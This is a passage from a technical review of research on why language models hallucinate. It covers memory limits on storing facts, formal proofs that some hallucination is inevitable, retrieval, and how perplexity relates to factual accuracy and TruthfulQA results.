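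A filter with *b* bits per fact therefore accepts at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of falsehoods. With 4 bits, it accepts at least 1 falsehood in 16, or about 23 of the 364 possible wrong birthdays for each person. With 10 bits, the minimum is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.36 wrong birthdays per person.

The 10-bit figure illustrates the formula but isn't a real limit for birthdays. One date in 365 isn't rare enough for the formula to hold at that level of memory. A date takes only 8.5 bits to write down, so 10 bits per person would store every birthday without error. The formula holds over a much wider range of memory sizes for something like 13-digit identifiers. Storing 10,000 random ones exactly would take about 31 bits each. With 10 bits each, a filter would accept about 10 billion false identifiers along with the 10,000 real ones.

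### Why the errors are as confident as the facts

A language model can express degrees of confidence, so Guo and Li also consider systems that give each claim a score between 0 and 1. Let *μ*_K be the distribution of scores on facts and *μ*_N the distribution on falsehoods. Guo and Li prove that, as facts become rare among the possible claims, the memory *B* needed for *n* facts satisfies

$$\frac{B}{n} \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

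They also prove that a system can get as close to this minimum as we like. The right-hand side is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the distribution of scores on facts differs from the distribution of scores on falsehoods. If the two distributions are the same, the system needs no memory, but its scores don't help distinguish facts from falsehoods.

The search through random filters explains the formula. Suppose each system on the list gives every claim a random score drawn from *μ*_N. We need a system that gives the *n* facts scores distributed like *μ*_K. Each system has a chance of about 2^(−*n* × divergence) of doing this, so the position on the list of the one we find takes about *n* × divergence bits to store.

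Next, Guo and Li measure errors by log loss. They prove that the solution that needs the least memory uses only two scores, although we might expect a system with little memory to express doubt by giving many claims intermediate scores. This solution gives every fact and a fraction *q* of falsehoods the same score, *x*\*, and gives all other falsehoods 0. It requires log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact, so *q* is again 2⁻ᵇ.

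Suppose the facts all score 0.9 and some falsehoods score 0.3. Those falsehoods add to the loss but don't save any memory, because the system still has to distinguish them from the facts. Lowering their scores to 0 removes their loss without using more memory. A falsehood that scores 0.9 does save memory, because the system no longer has to distinguish it from a fact. The system can't save memory by forgetting some facts completely, because a fact that scores 0 has an infinite log loss.

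### Why a confidence threshold doesn't help

Accepting only claims that score above some threshold cannot separate the remaining falsehoods from the facts, because they all have exactly the same score. If that score is 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 keeps all the falsehoods, and raising the threshold to 0.95 removes them but also removes every fact.

We could instead build a system that rejects some facts from the start. If it rejects a fraction *ε*_K of facts and accepts a fraction *ε*_N of falsehoods, the minimum memory per fact is

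$$(1-\varepsilon_K)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon_K}{\varepsilon_N} + \varepsilon_K\log_2\frac{\varepsilon_K}{1-\varepsilon_N}$$

With 4 bits per fact, this gives the following choices.

| Facts rejected | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A system that can't store everything can make fewer false claims if it also declines to confirm more true ones. This limit applies to any procedure that ends in a yes or a no, including a threshold on a model's probabilities or a long chain of checks. A system that accepts no falsehoods but still recognises some facts needs more memory per fact as the number of possible claims grows.

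### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first tested the theory on three small transformers, with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and all other 15-letter strings were false. At each training step, each model scored all the facts and an equal number of new false strings. Guo and Li trained the models with log loss and varied the weight on facts from a quarter to eight times the weight on falsehoods.

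Most false strings scored close to 0, but some scored as high as the facts. Storing the scores took about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same losses, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. Putting more weight on facts raised their scores but also gave more falsehoods high scores. When the weight on facts was small, the scores of both facts and falsehoods spread out, which doesn't fit the prediction that all facts share one score.

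They also varied how rare the facts were. When 0.3% of the possible strings were facts and both kinds of error had equal weight, the model used 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. At that minimum, about a third of all falsehoods would have the same score as the facts, so these models were extremely short of memory. When 30% of the strings were facts, the model used 40–45% more memory than the minimum.

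The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze the model and trained LoRA adapters to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit identifiers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They gave the false ISBNs real prefixes and valid check digits to make them look realistic.

All 12 training runs used 14–22% more memory than the minimum. The facts clustered near one high score, as did some falsehoods, though the results matched the theory less closely than those from the small transformers. Qwen's earlier training helped it learn the task faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs. In one ISBN run, the adapter stored about 3.44 bits per fact. With that much memory, even a perfectly efficient system that recognised every real ISBN would accept about 1 in 11 false ones.

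The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth as much as the small transformers did. The number of parameters can therefore greatly overstate the memory a model has for a particular set of facts.

### Whether next-token prediction has the same effect

The models in both experiments learned from claims labelled true or false. A base model learns from text that doesn't list the other 364 dates for each person and label them wrong. This difference affects how confident we should expect its errors to be.

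For a given amount of memory, Guo and Li's theorem fixes the fraction of falsehoods that share the facts' score. The score depends on how much weight training gives to facts and to falsehoods. Suppose a system has 4 bits per birthday, so it can't distinguish 1 falsehood in 16 from a fact. If its training data contains equal numbers of true and false claims, there are 16 facts for every such falsehood. Its log loss is lowest if it gives the facts and these falsehoods a score of 16/17, or about 94%.

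That score is calibrated for the claims used in training. But if we ask the system about all 365 dates for each person, it gives a score of 94% to the right date and to each of about 23 wrong ones. If it had seen all 365 dates equally often in training, its best score for each of those same dates would have been about 4%. It would still have confused the same claims, but its scores would have reflected its uncertainty.

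Next-token prediction is closer to the case with low scores. Suppose a text states everyone's birthday equally often and a base model has 4 bits of memory per birthday. Without memory, encoding each birthday takes 8.5 bits. The memory can reduce this by at most 4 bits on average, so the loss can't fall below about 4.5 bits per birthday.

A model can reach that minimum by narrowing each birthday down to about 23 equally likely dates, or by storing 47% of the birthdays exactly and giving all 365 dates equal probabilities for everyone else. In both cases, every wrong date has a low probability, and where the model is uncertain, its answers would vary if we asked the same question repeatedly. A model that often gave a wrong date a 94% probability would have a higher loss.

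If limited memory usually made base models overconfident, we would expect the smallest models to be the worst calibrated. But in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, calibration varied little with size.

Guo and Li's result about confident errors therefore applies most directly when developers train a model to judge whether claims are true. It doesn't establish the fourth premise for base models, because next-token loss is lower on average when a model spreads its probability over the answers it can't distinguish. Their limit on yes-or-no judgements does apply to base models, but it applies equally to models trained with any other objective. A model with too little memory for the facts can't recognise all of them without accepting some falsehoods.

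### Which facts the loss leaves out

The compression objective influences which facts a model fails to store. Each bit of memory used to store a birthday can save up to 1,000 bits of code length if the birthday appears 1,000 times in the training text, but at most 10 bits if it appears 10 times. A model that minimises log loss should therefore store frequent facts first.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, turn this idea into an optimisation problem. Suppose a model has *C* bits of memory, and topic *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of the text. If the model spends *m*ᵢ bits on that topic, the extra loss that remains is *D*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ). The best way to divide the memory is to

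$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,D_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le C$$

If each additional bit of memory used on a topic helps less than the one before, the model should always use its next bit where it reduces the total loss most. A topic that is rare enough never gets any memory, because learning more details of common topics always reduces the loss more. Repeating the rare facts in training doesn't change this if every topic keeps the same share of the text.

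In experiments with invented biographies, Pan, Wang and colleagues made a few people appear very often and most appear rarely. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the training data. Larger models learned rarer facts. The researchers saw a similar cut-off when they trained models on real web pages and tested them on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure subjects. There they used a measure of each answer's popularity instead of counting exactly how often the fact occurred.

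These results show that a model can fail to learn a fact that appears hundreds of times in training. Pan, Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy and loss, so their results don't show that the model's wrong answers are confident.

Next-token loss also gives junk text the same weight as useful text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every token of useful biography, their models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even though they still saw each useful fact 100 times. When every useful passage began with a special marker, the drop was only a factor of 2. The marker works like the name of a reliable website, and the models learned without further help that the text after it was worth remembering. Developers can therefore improve a model's memory for facts without changing the objective or the number of parameters.

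For the largest models, storage may not be the main difficulty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Limited storage doesn't explain why a model fails to recall a fact it has stored.

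### Getting facts from outside the model

A model can also use information in its prompt. Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, describe hallucination as a failure to recover an answer from too little information, and they use a formula much like Guo and Li's. If a model gives the right answer a probability *q*, the evidence needed to raise it to *p* is at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

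Raising a probability from 10% to 95% takes 2.9 bits, and raising it from 2% takes 5.1 bits. In one experiment, Chlon and colleagues gave a model four passages with each question and varied how many of them supported the answer. Going from no supporting passages to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and reduced hallucination by 17.6 points.

The finding that relevant evidence helps is limited support for the formula, because almost any theory would predict it. The information is also missing from the prompt, not from the model's parameters. The 2026 version of the paper has a narrower subject, yes-or-no judgements based on supplied evidence.

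Retrieval systems supply such evidence automatically by searching documents or a database. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that this avoids the memory limit. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2 to the power *bP* possible parameter settings. To answer every question from memory, it needs a different setting for each possible set of answers, so the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

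A model with a database needs much less. To find where someone was born, it has to recognise that the question is about a birthplace, copy the person's name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer that can do this for any number of people. Its size depends on how many types of question it handles, but not on how many facts are in the database.

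They tested this with very small transformers and invented people, each with a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. To recall at least 95% of the facts from memory, a model needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. With a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts had mostly memorised them and did badly when given a new database. Those trained on more had learned to look facts up and could do so in databases they had never seen.

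Retrieval works only if the source is correct and the model searches when it needs to and finds the right entry. A model that looks up every fact doesn't need to remember any of them. But if it searches only when it doesn't recognise the answer, it must first use its memory to determine whether the fact is stored, and Guo and Li's limit applies to that step.

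## Proofs of inevitability that do not depend on the loss

The theorem about calibrated generators applies to base models because log loss keeps *δ* small. Other proofs cover any language model, whatever its training objective, and people often cite them to show that nobody can eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, calls hallucination "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains".

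A proof that holds for every training objective gives no reason to blame compression. It could still support the fifth premise, that later training can't repair the problem, because it would cover assistants as well as base models. Whether it does depends on what "inevitable" means in each proof.

### A truth function built to defeat the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to every question. They assume a truth function, which gives the only correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

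Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. List the models. The list could contain every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which includes all the language models in use. Each stage of a model's training has its own place on the list.
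2. List the questions, for example by length and then alphabetically.
3. Write down every model's answer to every question.
4. Define the truth so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on.

Suppose the answers are numbers, and the lists begin like this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 2 | 5 |
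| Model 2 | 7 | **4** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 4 | **9** |
| Truth | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Each true answer is one more than the bold number above it, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. More training doesn't prevent this, because it only turns a model into one from another row.

Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors from each model by making the true answer to each question differ from the answers of several models. The answer to question 3 must differ from those of models 1, 2 and 3, and the answer to question 1,000 from those of the first thousand models. One way to do this is to add one to the largest of these answers, which gives the same truth row as in the table. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 1,000 about every question from the thousandth onwards.

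The argument depends only on a model's answers. Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside the objective function, the architecture and the training details. The theorem therefore applies equally to a model trained to compress text, a model rewarded for true answers, and a program written by hand.

### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is some truth function that they all get wrong. It doesn't show that the facts of our world form such a function. In the example, a program that follows the rule for the truth row outputs 8, 5 and 10 and never makes an error. Such a program exists because Xu and colleagues' truth function is computable, but it runs too slowly to be on the list.

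Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. Some real tasks exceed a model's computing power. One of their examples is listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet, which for *n* = 50 means about 10¹⁵ strings. But birthdays aren't hard in this way, since looking up any of them in a table of names and dates takes almost no computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power.

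Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that this definition of hallucination makes impossibility easy to prove. The definition requires a model to identify the whole truth function from a finite number of examples. If a sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1 and the truth function allows either number to come next, no model can tell which one it will be.

A model can also decline to answer, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that always declines never hallucinates. They argue that once a model answers a question outside its training data, its answer is wrong in some formal world, but that world may not be ours. They also exempt models that use a database or other outside knowledge, because these have information beyond their training examples.

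Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) draw a stronger conclusion in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They argue that every stage, from collecting training data to checking facts, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations.

In one of their proofs, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model stating that there are true facts outside its training data. They count this as a hallucination if it is false, and also if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it. But a true statement isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, and this one is plainly true. The proof therefore supports the claim that training data is always incomplete, but not that a model must state falsehoods.

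Banerjee and colleagues' other proofs rely on undecidable problems, such as whether a program will accept an input. No single method can solve this problem for all programs and inputs, and they infer that a model can't determine in advance whether it will retrieve the right fact. But undecidability doesn't give every model a positive probability of error on every question. For example, a program that looks up capital cities in a correct table will always get them right.

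### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept and strengthen the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They construct a single truth function that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many questions. No program can compute this function, because such a program would be a model that makes no errors. They then prove that suitable training can still make the probability of an error as small as we like.

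Both results can be true because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors. But the chance that it gets the next question wrong is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

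Let *μ* be the distribution of the questions people ask, *h*(*S*) the model's answer to question *S*, and *F*(*S*) the set of acceptable answers. For any *F* that gives every question at least one acceptable answer, any *μ* and any *ε* above zero, enough training data makes it as likely as we like that

$$\Pr_{S\sim\mu}\bigl(h(S)\notin F(S)\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

The training questions must come from the same distribution *μ*, and all the training answers must be acceptable. An acceptable answer needn't be yes or no. For a mathematical statement that the standard axioms can't settle, an acceptable answer could be that they neither prove nor disprove it.

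The proof uses a "rote memoriser", which stores the questions and answers it has seen and outputs an empty string for any other question. With enough data, it has seen nearly all the questions that people are likely to ask.

The memoriser can need an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case it would have to see most of them. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about language. For any method and any fixed amount of data, some truth function and some distribution of questions give an expected error rate of at least 50%.

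Their theorem therefore shows only that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors we see, not that real models will make few errors. The explanation has to come from the data or the algorithm. The bound based on the singleton rate is more informative here because it applies to a given amount of data.

### A game of generating valid strings

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) instead study a game between a generator and an opponent. A "language" in this game is an infinite set of valid strings, which could represent true statements. Both players know a list of possible languages. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

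The opponent secretly chooses a language from the list and names one of its strings in each round. The opponent can name the strings in any order but must eventually name all of them. After each one, the generator has to output a string that the opponent hasn't named. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of rounds, it outputs only valid strings.

Suppose the strings are house numbers on a street. Every even number has a house, but on the odd side the houses either stop at some point or go on forever. If the opponent has named houses 2, 5 and 8, the generator knows that house 3 exists, but house 7 may not. It can always avoid a mistake by naming a new even number.

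Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every countable list of languages. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had earlier shown that, for many lists, identifying *which* language the opponent chose is impossible. On the street, for example, no one can tell from a finite number of houses that the odd side goes on forever.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the method. In each round, the method considers languages that contain all the strings seen so far and arranges some of them in a sequence, each inside the one before. It then outputs a string from a language far along the sequence. Eventually the correct language is in the sequence, and all the later ones lie inside it, so their strings are valid. In the street example, this means assuming that the odd side ends at the highest odd number the opponent has named.

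### Validity and breadth

This method avoids errors by narrowing its output. As Kalavasis and colleagues point out, a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates either. They say that a generator has breadth if it can output every valid string it hasn't yet seen, and ask whether a generator with breadth can output only valid strings.

The generator can't do this on the street. Suppose the odd side ends at 1, and the opponent names houses until the range of strings the generator could output matches this street exactly. The opponent then names house 3 and continues until the range matches the street whose odd side ends at 3, then does the same with 5, and so on. If the generator never matches one of these streets, it fails on that street. If it matches them all, the opponent eventually names every house on a street whose odd side never ends, but the generator keeps returning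 to ranges that leave out infinitely many of those houses, so it fails on the endless street.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every list of languages in which nobody could identify the chosen language from examples. Their theorem covers all generators that write one token at a time. We can check whether such a generator could ever produce a given string by following the string token by token. If it could produce exactly the valid strings, we could use these checks to identify the language the opponent had chosen, which is impossible for such a list.

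"Inevitable" here means that a generator with breadth must be able to produce at least one invalid string. The theorem gives no minimum for how often it does so. Standard language models give every token a nonzero probability, so unless developers cut off unlikely tokens, even a very reliable model can produce an invalid string.

The conflict also disappears if the generator receives examples of invalid strings. In the street example, the generator could treat the odd side as endless until it receives an odd number with no house. Only finitely many streets would then remain possible. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with these negative examples, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list, and they suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples. Their result counts against the fifth premise.

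A generator can also cover a large part of a language over the whole game, even if its range is too narrow at any one moment. For example, when the opponent names house 99, the generator can safely name the lower odd numbers. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report that a generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover at least half of the language. It can't guarantee more because the opponent also names a string in every round and can name about half of the language first.

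This average allows large gaps in coverage. When Kleinberg and Wei required coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language, the best possible guarantee could be any fraction from zero to a half, depending on the list.

### Errors at a fixed rate

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator makes only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may keep making errors forever, as long as the errors occur in at most a fraction *β* of rounds in the long run.

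Suppose a road forks in two after every village. The first village has one house, the second has two, the third has three, and so on. The opponent chooses an endless route, and each house along it stands for a valid string. Once the opponent has named one house in a village, the generator can safely name the others. When the opponent has named every house in the village, the generator has to guess which way the route goes next, and on the worst route it always guesses wrong.

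After 100 villages, the generator has made 100 errors in 5,050 rounds, or 2%. After 1,000 villages, its error rate is 0.2%. The errors never stop, but their share of the rounds approaches zero. If every village had four houses instead, the error rate would stay at 25%.

Panigrahi and colleagues use more elaborate versions of this construction to prove that for every *β* above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve an error rate of *β* but no lower. At the extreme, where the language could be any infinite set of whole numbers, an opponent can prevent the generator from ever being right by always naming a number larger than any so far. For some collections, no generator can guarantee that it will cover any positive share of the language, whatever its error rate.

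All these collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages can't be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, and for countable collections a generator needs to make only finitely many errors. The hierarchy therefore doesn't imply any particular rate of hallucination for real language models.

### How log loss affects the trade-off

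The table compares these results with the earlier theorem about calibrated generators, the only one of them with a condition that log loss encourages.

| Proof | What is inevitable | Condition on training |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | At least one error, or infinitely many, for a truth function built to defeat the models | None |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Infinitely many errors, but with a probability that can be as small as we like | Enough correct examples, for the small probability |
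| Kalavasis and colleagues | At least one invalid string in the range of any generator with breadth | Only valid examples |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Errors in a fixed share of rounds, for some uncountable collections | Only valid examples |
| Kalai and colleagues | Errors at about the singleton rate, for arbitrary facts | A small *δ* |

Although Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem holds for any objective, log loss affects which side of the trade-off a model falls on. Log loss requires breadth, because it is infinite for any text to which the model gives zero probability. It penalises invalid texts only indirectly, by reducing the probability left for valid ones. Moving 1% of a perfect model's probability to invalid texts, by scaling down every valid text's probability by 1%, adds only about 0.015 bits per text.

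Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that it measures how far the model's own output departs from the true distribution, would produce the opposite preference. This reversed divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to an invalid text, but stays finite if the model leaves out some valid ones. Developers can't calculate it from training text alone, because they would also need to know which of the model's new statements are valid.

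## Whether lower perplexity goes with greater truthfulness

Log loss gives a model a strong reason to cover every subject in its training text, but only a weak reason to keep false statements out. The proofs therefore leave open whether the models that compress text best are also the most truthful. That question can mean four different things:

1. Do models with a lower loss on new text know more facts?
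2. Does a single model become more truthful as its loss falls during training?
3. Is a text that a model writes more likely to be true if the model gives it a low perplexity?
4. Does a model give true answers a higher probability than false ones?

### Models that compress better know more facts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models from different developers. They collected roughly 100 million characters each of web text, computer code and mathematics papers, choosing recent material that the models were unlikely to have trained on. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress this text, then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

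In each of the three areas, the average score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect line. For TriviaQA, which Nakkiran and colleagues also used, the correlation was −0.951 across the 19 general-purpose models.

The relation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of computer code with scores on knowledge questions. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because those models had probably seen some of the questions in training. As we would expect, these models scored higher than their compression predicted.

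Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the test for coding. They first lightly trained each base model further so that differences in how well the models handled the question format wouldn't distort the scores. Models that compressed better still scored higher, but the relationship was logarithmic rather than linear, so the same saving in bits didn't always bring the same improvement.

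Huang and colleagues gave the models at most 1,900 tokens of context, so the relation may not hold for long documents. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models had low perplexity on long prompts but failed to retrieve information from the middle.

TriviaQA measures factual accuracy and gives no credit for declining to answer. The correlation between lower loss and higher TriviaQA scores therefore shows that models with lower loss know more, but not that they avoid guessing when they don't know. It also doesn't show that their confidence is more accurate, since semantic calibration varies little with model size.

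### Why average loss can hide a difference in accuracy

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, but only a few tokens state facts that a reader might want to check. Most of the loss comes from choices of wording. Suppose an encyclopedia article has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 are names, dates or other facts. Two models could compress the article equally well as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
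|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 990 other tokens | 2.00 bits | 1.96 bits |
| Loss on each of the 10 factual tokens | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Total for the article | 1,990 bits | 1,990 bits |
| Perplexity | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Chance of producing the right factual token | 50% | 3% |

Model B is far worse at facts, but a 2% improvement on wording makes up for it. The strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found suggests that such pairs are rare among ordinary base models. Larger models trained on more text usually get better at both wording and facts, so a low average loss is a good sign of knowledge even though facts contribute little to that loss. We should expect the correlation to weaken when a change in training affects wording and facts unequally.

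A second problem arises even if every token is a factual answer, because log loss depends on both accuracy and confidence. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence *c*, and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its average loss in bits is

$$L = -a\log_2 c - (1-a)\log_2(1-c)$$

Two models can have almost the same perplexity but very different accuracy. On questions with two possible answers, a model that assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of 1 bit per question and is right half the time. Suppose another model is right on 90% of questions but always assigns 99.9% to the answer it chooses. Its loss is almost zero when it is right and about 10 bits when it is wrong, which also averages to about 1 bit per question.

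A less accurate model can also have lower perplexity. A model that is right on 90% of questions but only 60% confident in its answers has a loss of 0.80 bits, while one that is right on 80% of them and 80% confident has a loss of 0.72 bits.

These examples depend on at least one model being miscalibrated, but calibration doesn't entirely remove the problem. Two calibrated models can have the same average loss but different accuracy. Suppose a model answering two-choice questions is certain and correct on half of them, and gives each answer 50% on the rest. It is right 75% of the time and has an average loss of 0.5 bits. A model that is 89% confident on every question and right on 89% of them has the same loss.

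Veličković and colleagues also proved that averaging the loss can almost completely hide a confident error. Their theorem applies to transformers that copy strings of bits, and covers most of the usual ways of representing a token's position. Suppose a model can copy a string of zeros of any length with near certainty. If the last of many zeros is changed to a one, the input changes so little that the model's output barely changes, so it writes all zeros again and gets the last bit wrong. If it gave the right bit a probability of 1/1,024, the error adds 10 bits to the total loss, which raises the average over a 1,000-bit string by only 0.01.

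This happened in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings got longer, the models became less likely to copy the final one correctly, while their perplexities on the two strings moved closer together.

### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

Most documents agree on the answer to a typical trivia question, so a model that learns the text better usually learns the right answer. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test cases where learning the text better could instead teach the model a wrong answer. They argued that larger models would make fewer errors that come from failing to learn patterns in the text, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). But they also argued that larger models would repeat popular misconceptions more often, because the text contains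 them.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested an initial set of questions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions.

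The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. This is partly because small models often gave answers with little content. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. The larger models' answers were more informative overall, so they had more opportunities to be wrong.

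But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which they couldn't avoid the question. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to prewritten true and false answers. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful than a 125-million-parameter model, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that Lin and colleagues chose their questions to make GPT-3 175B fail, which was therefore bound to score badly. However, the paper notes that larger models also did worse in the GPT-2, GPT-J and T5 families, which were not used to select the questions.

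Lin and colleagues also tested whether the larger models did worse because of the questions' unusual form. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. A question about smashing a mirror could become one about smashing a window. On the changed questions, truthfulness improved with size in every family. This is good evidence that the misconceptions themselves caused most of the decline. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the decline as "unwanted imitation".

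The decline in TruthfulQA scores with model size didn't last. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. These scored higher, but still well below humans. By 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that even larger models had reversed the trend, and scores now rose with size.

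The reversal shows that larger models don't have to repeat more misconceptions, but we can't attribute it to lower loss alone, because human feedback and web search change more than a model's ability to predict text. A better predictor might also recognise more reliably whether a question calls for a medical answer or a superstition, but these results can't separate that effect from the effects of later training.

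### What happens as one model trains

Comparing different models mixes the effects of size, data and training method. Following a single model through training removes some of these differences. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) did this in *Emergent Inabilities?* with Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and their developers saved copies at regular intervals. Michaelov and Bergen tested eight copies of each model, the earliest saved after 4 billion tokens.

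Scores on both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell during training, and they fell faster in the larger models, which also scored lower overall. Michaelov and Bergen tracked the number of training tokens instead of the loss, but training on more text normally lowers the loss. Learning to predict text better therefore seems to have made these models assign more probability to misconceptions, as Lin and colleagues expected.

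The Pythia models are small by current standards, and Michaelov and Bergen note that some developers were already training on 2 trillion tokens by 2023. The Pythia result may hold only for an early stage of training, when a model has learned popular myths but not yet the contexts in which people correct them.

On questions that don't involve common misconceptions, lower loss usually brings better answers if the test resembles the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths as in training, up to 16 bits, accuracy and log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities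 because it was very confident even when it was wrong, and perplexity penalizes confident errors heavily.

A model's loss can also fall without the model learning about rare subjects. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles related to AI, mostly on products and companies that couldn't have appeared in its earlier training data. After training, they gave the model an article's title and had it write the text. They then split the text into individual claims and measured the share that the real article supported, a score called FactScore.

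Ordinary training raised the score on the AI articles from 32.9% to 37.7%. GPT-J was also trained with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single passage can have much influence on the model. With the stronger of two privacy settings, the training loss still fell steadily, but the score ended at 31.6%. The difference from the original model's 32.9% could be chance, so the private model had gained no measurable knowledge of the AI articles. Those articles made up only 0.6% of the training articles, so the loss could fall without the model learning what they said.

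### The perplexity of what a model writes

Training loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. We can also calculate the perplexity of text that the model wrote, which shows how probable its choices were. If low-perplexity output were usually true, readers could use perplexity to decide which answers to trust.

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether lower perplexity goes with greater truthfulness in articles their models generated. On science topics, text from the model with the weaker privacy setting often had lower perplexity than text on the same topic from the model trained without privacy, but its average FactScore was lower, at 53.6% compared with 56.1%. Among individual texts, they found no useful relation between perplexity and FactScore, since many texts with low perplexity also had low scores.

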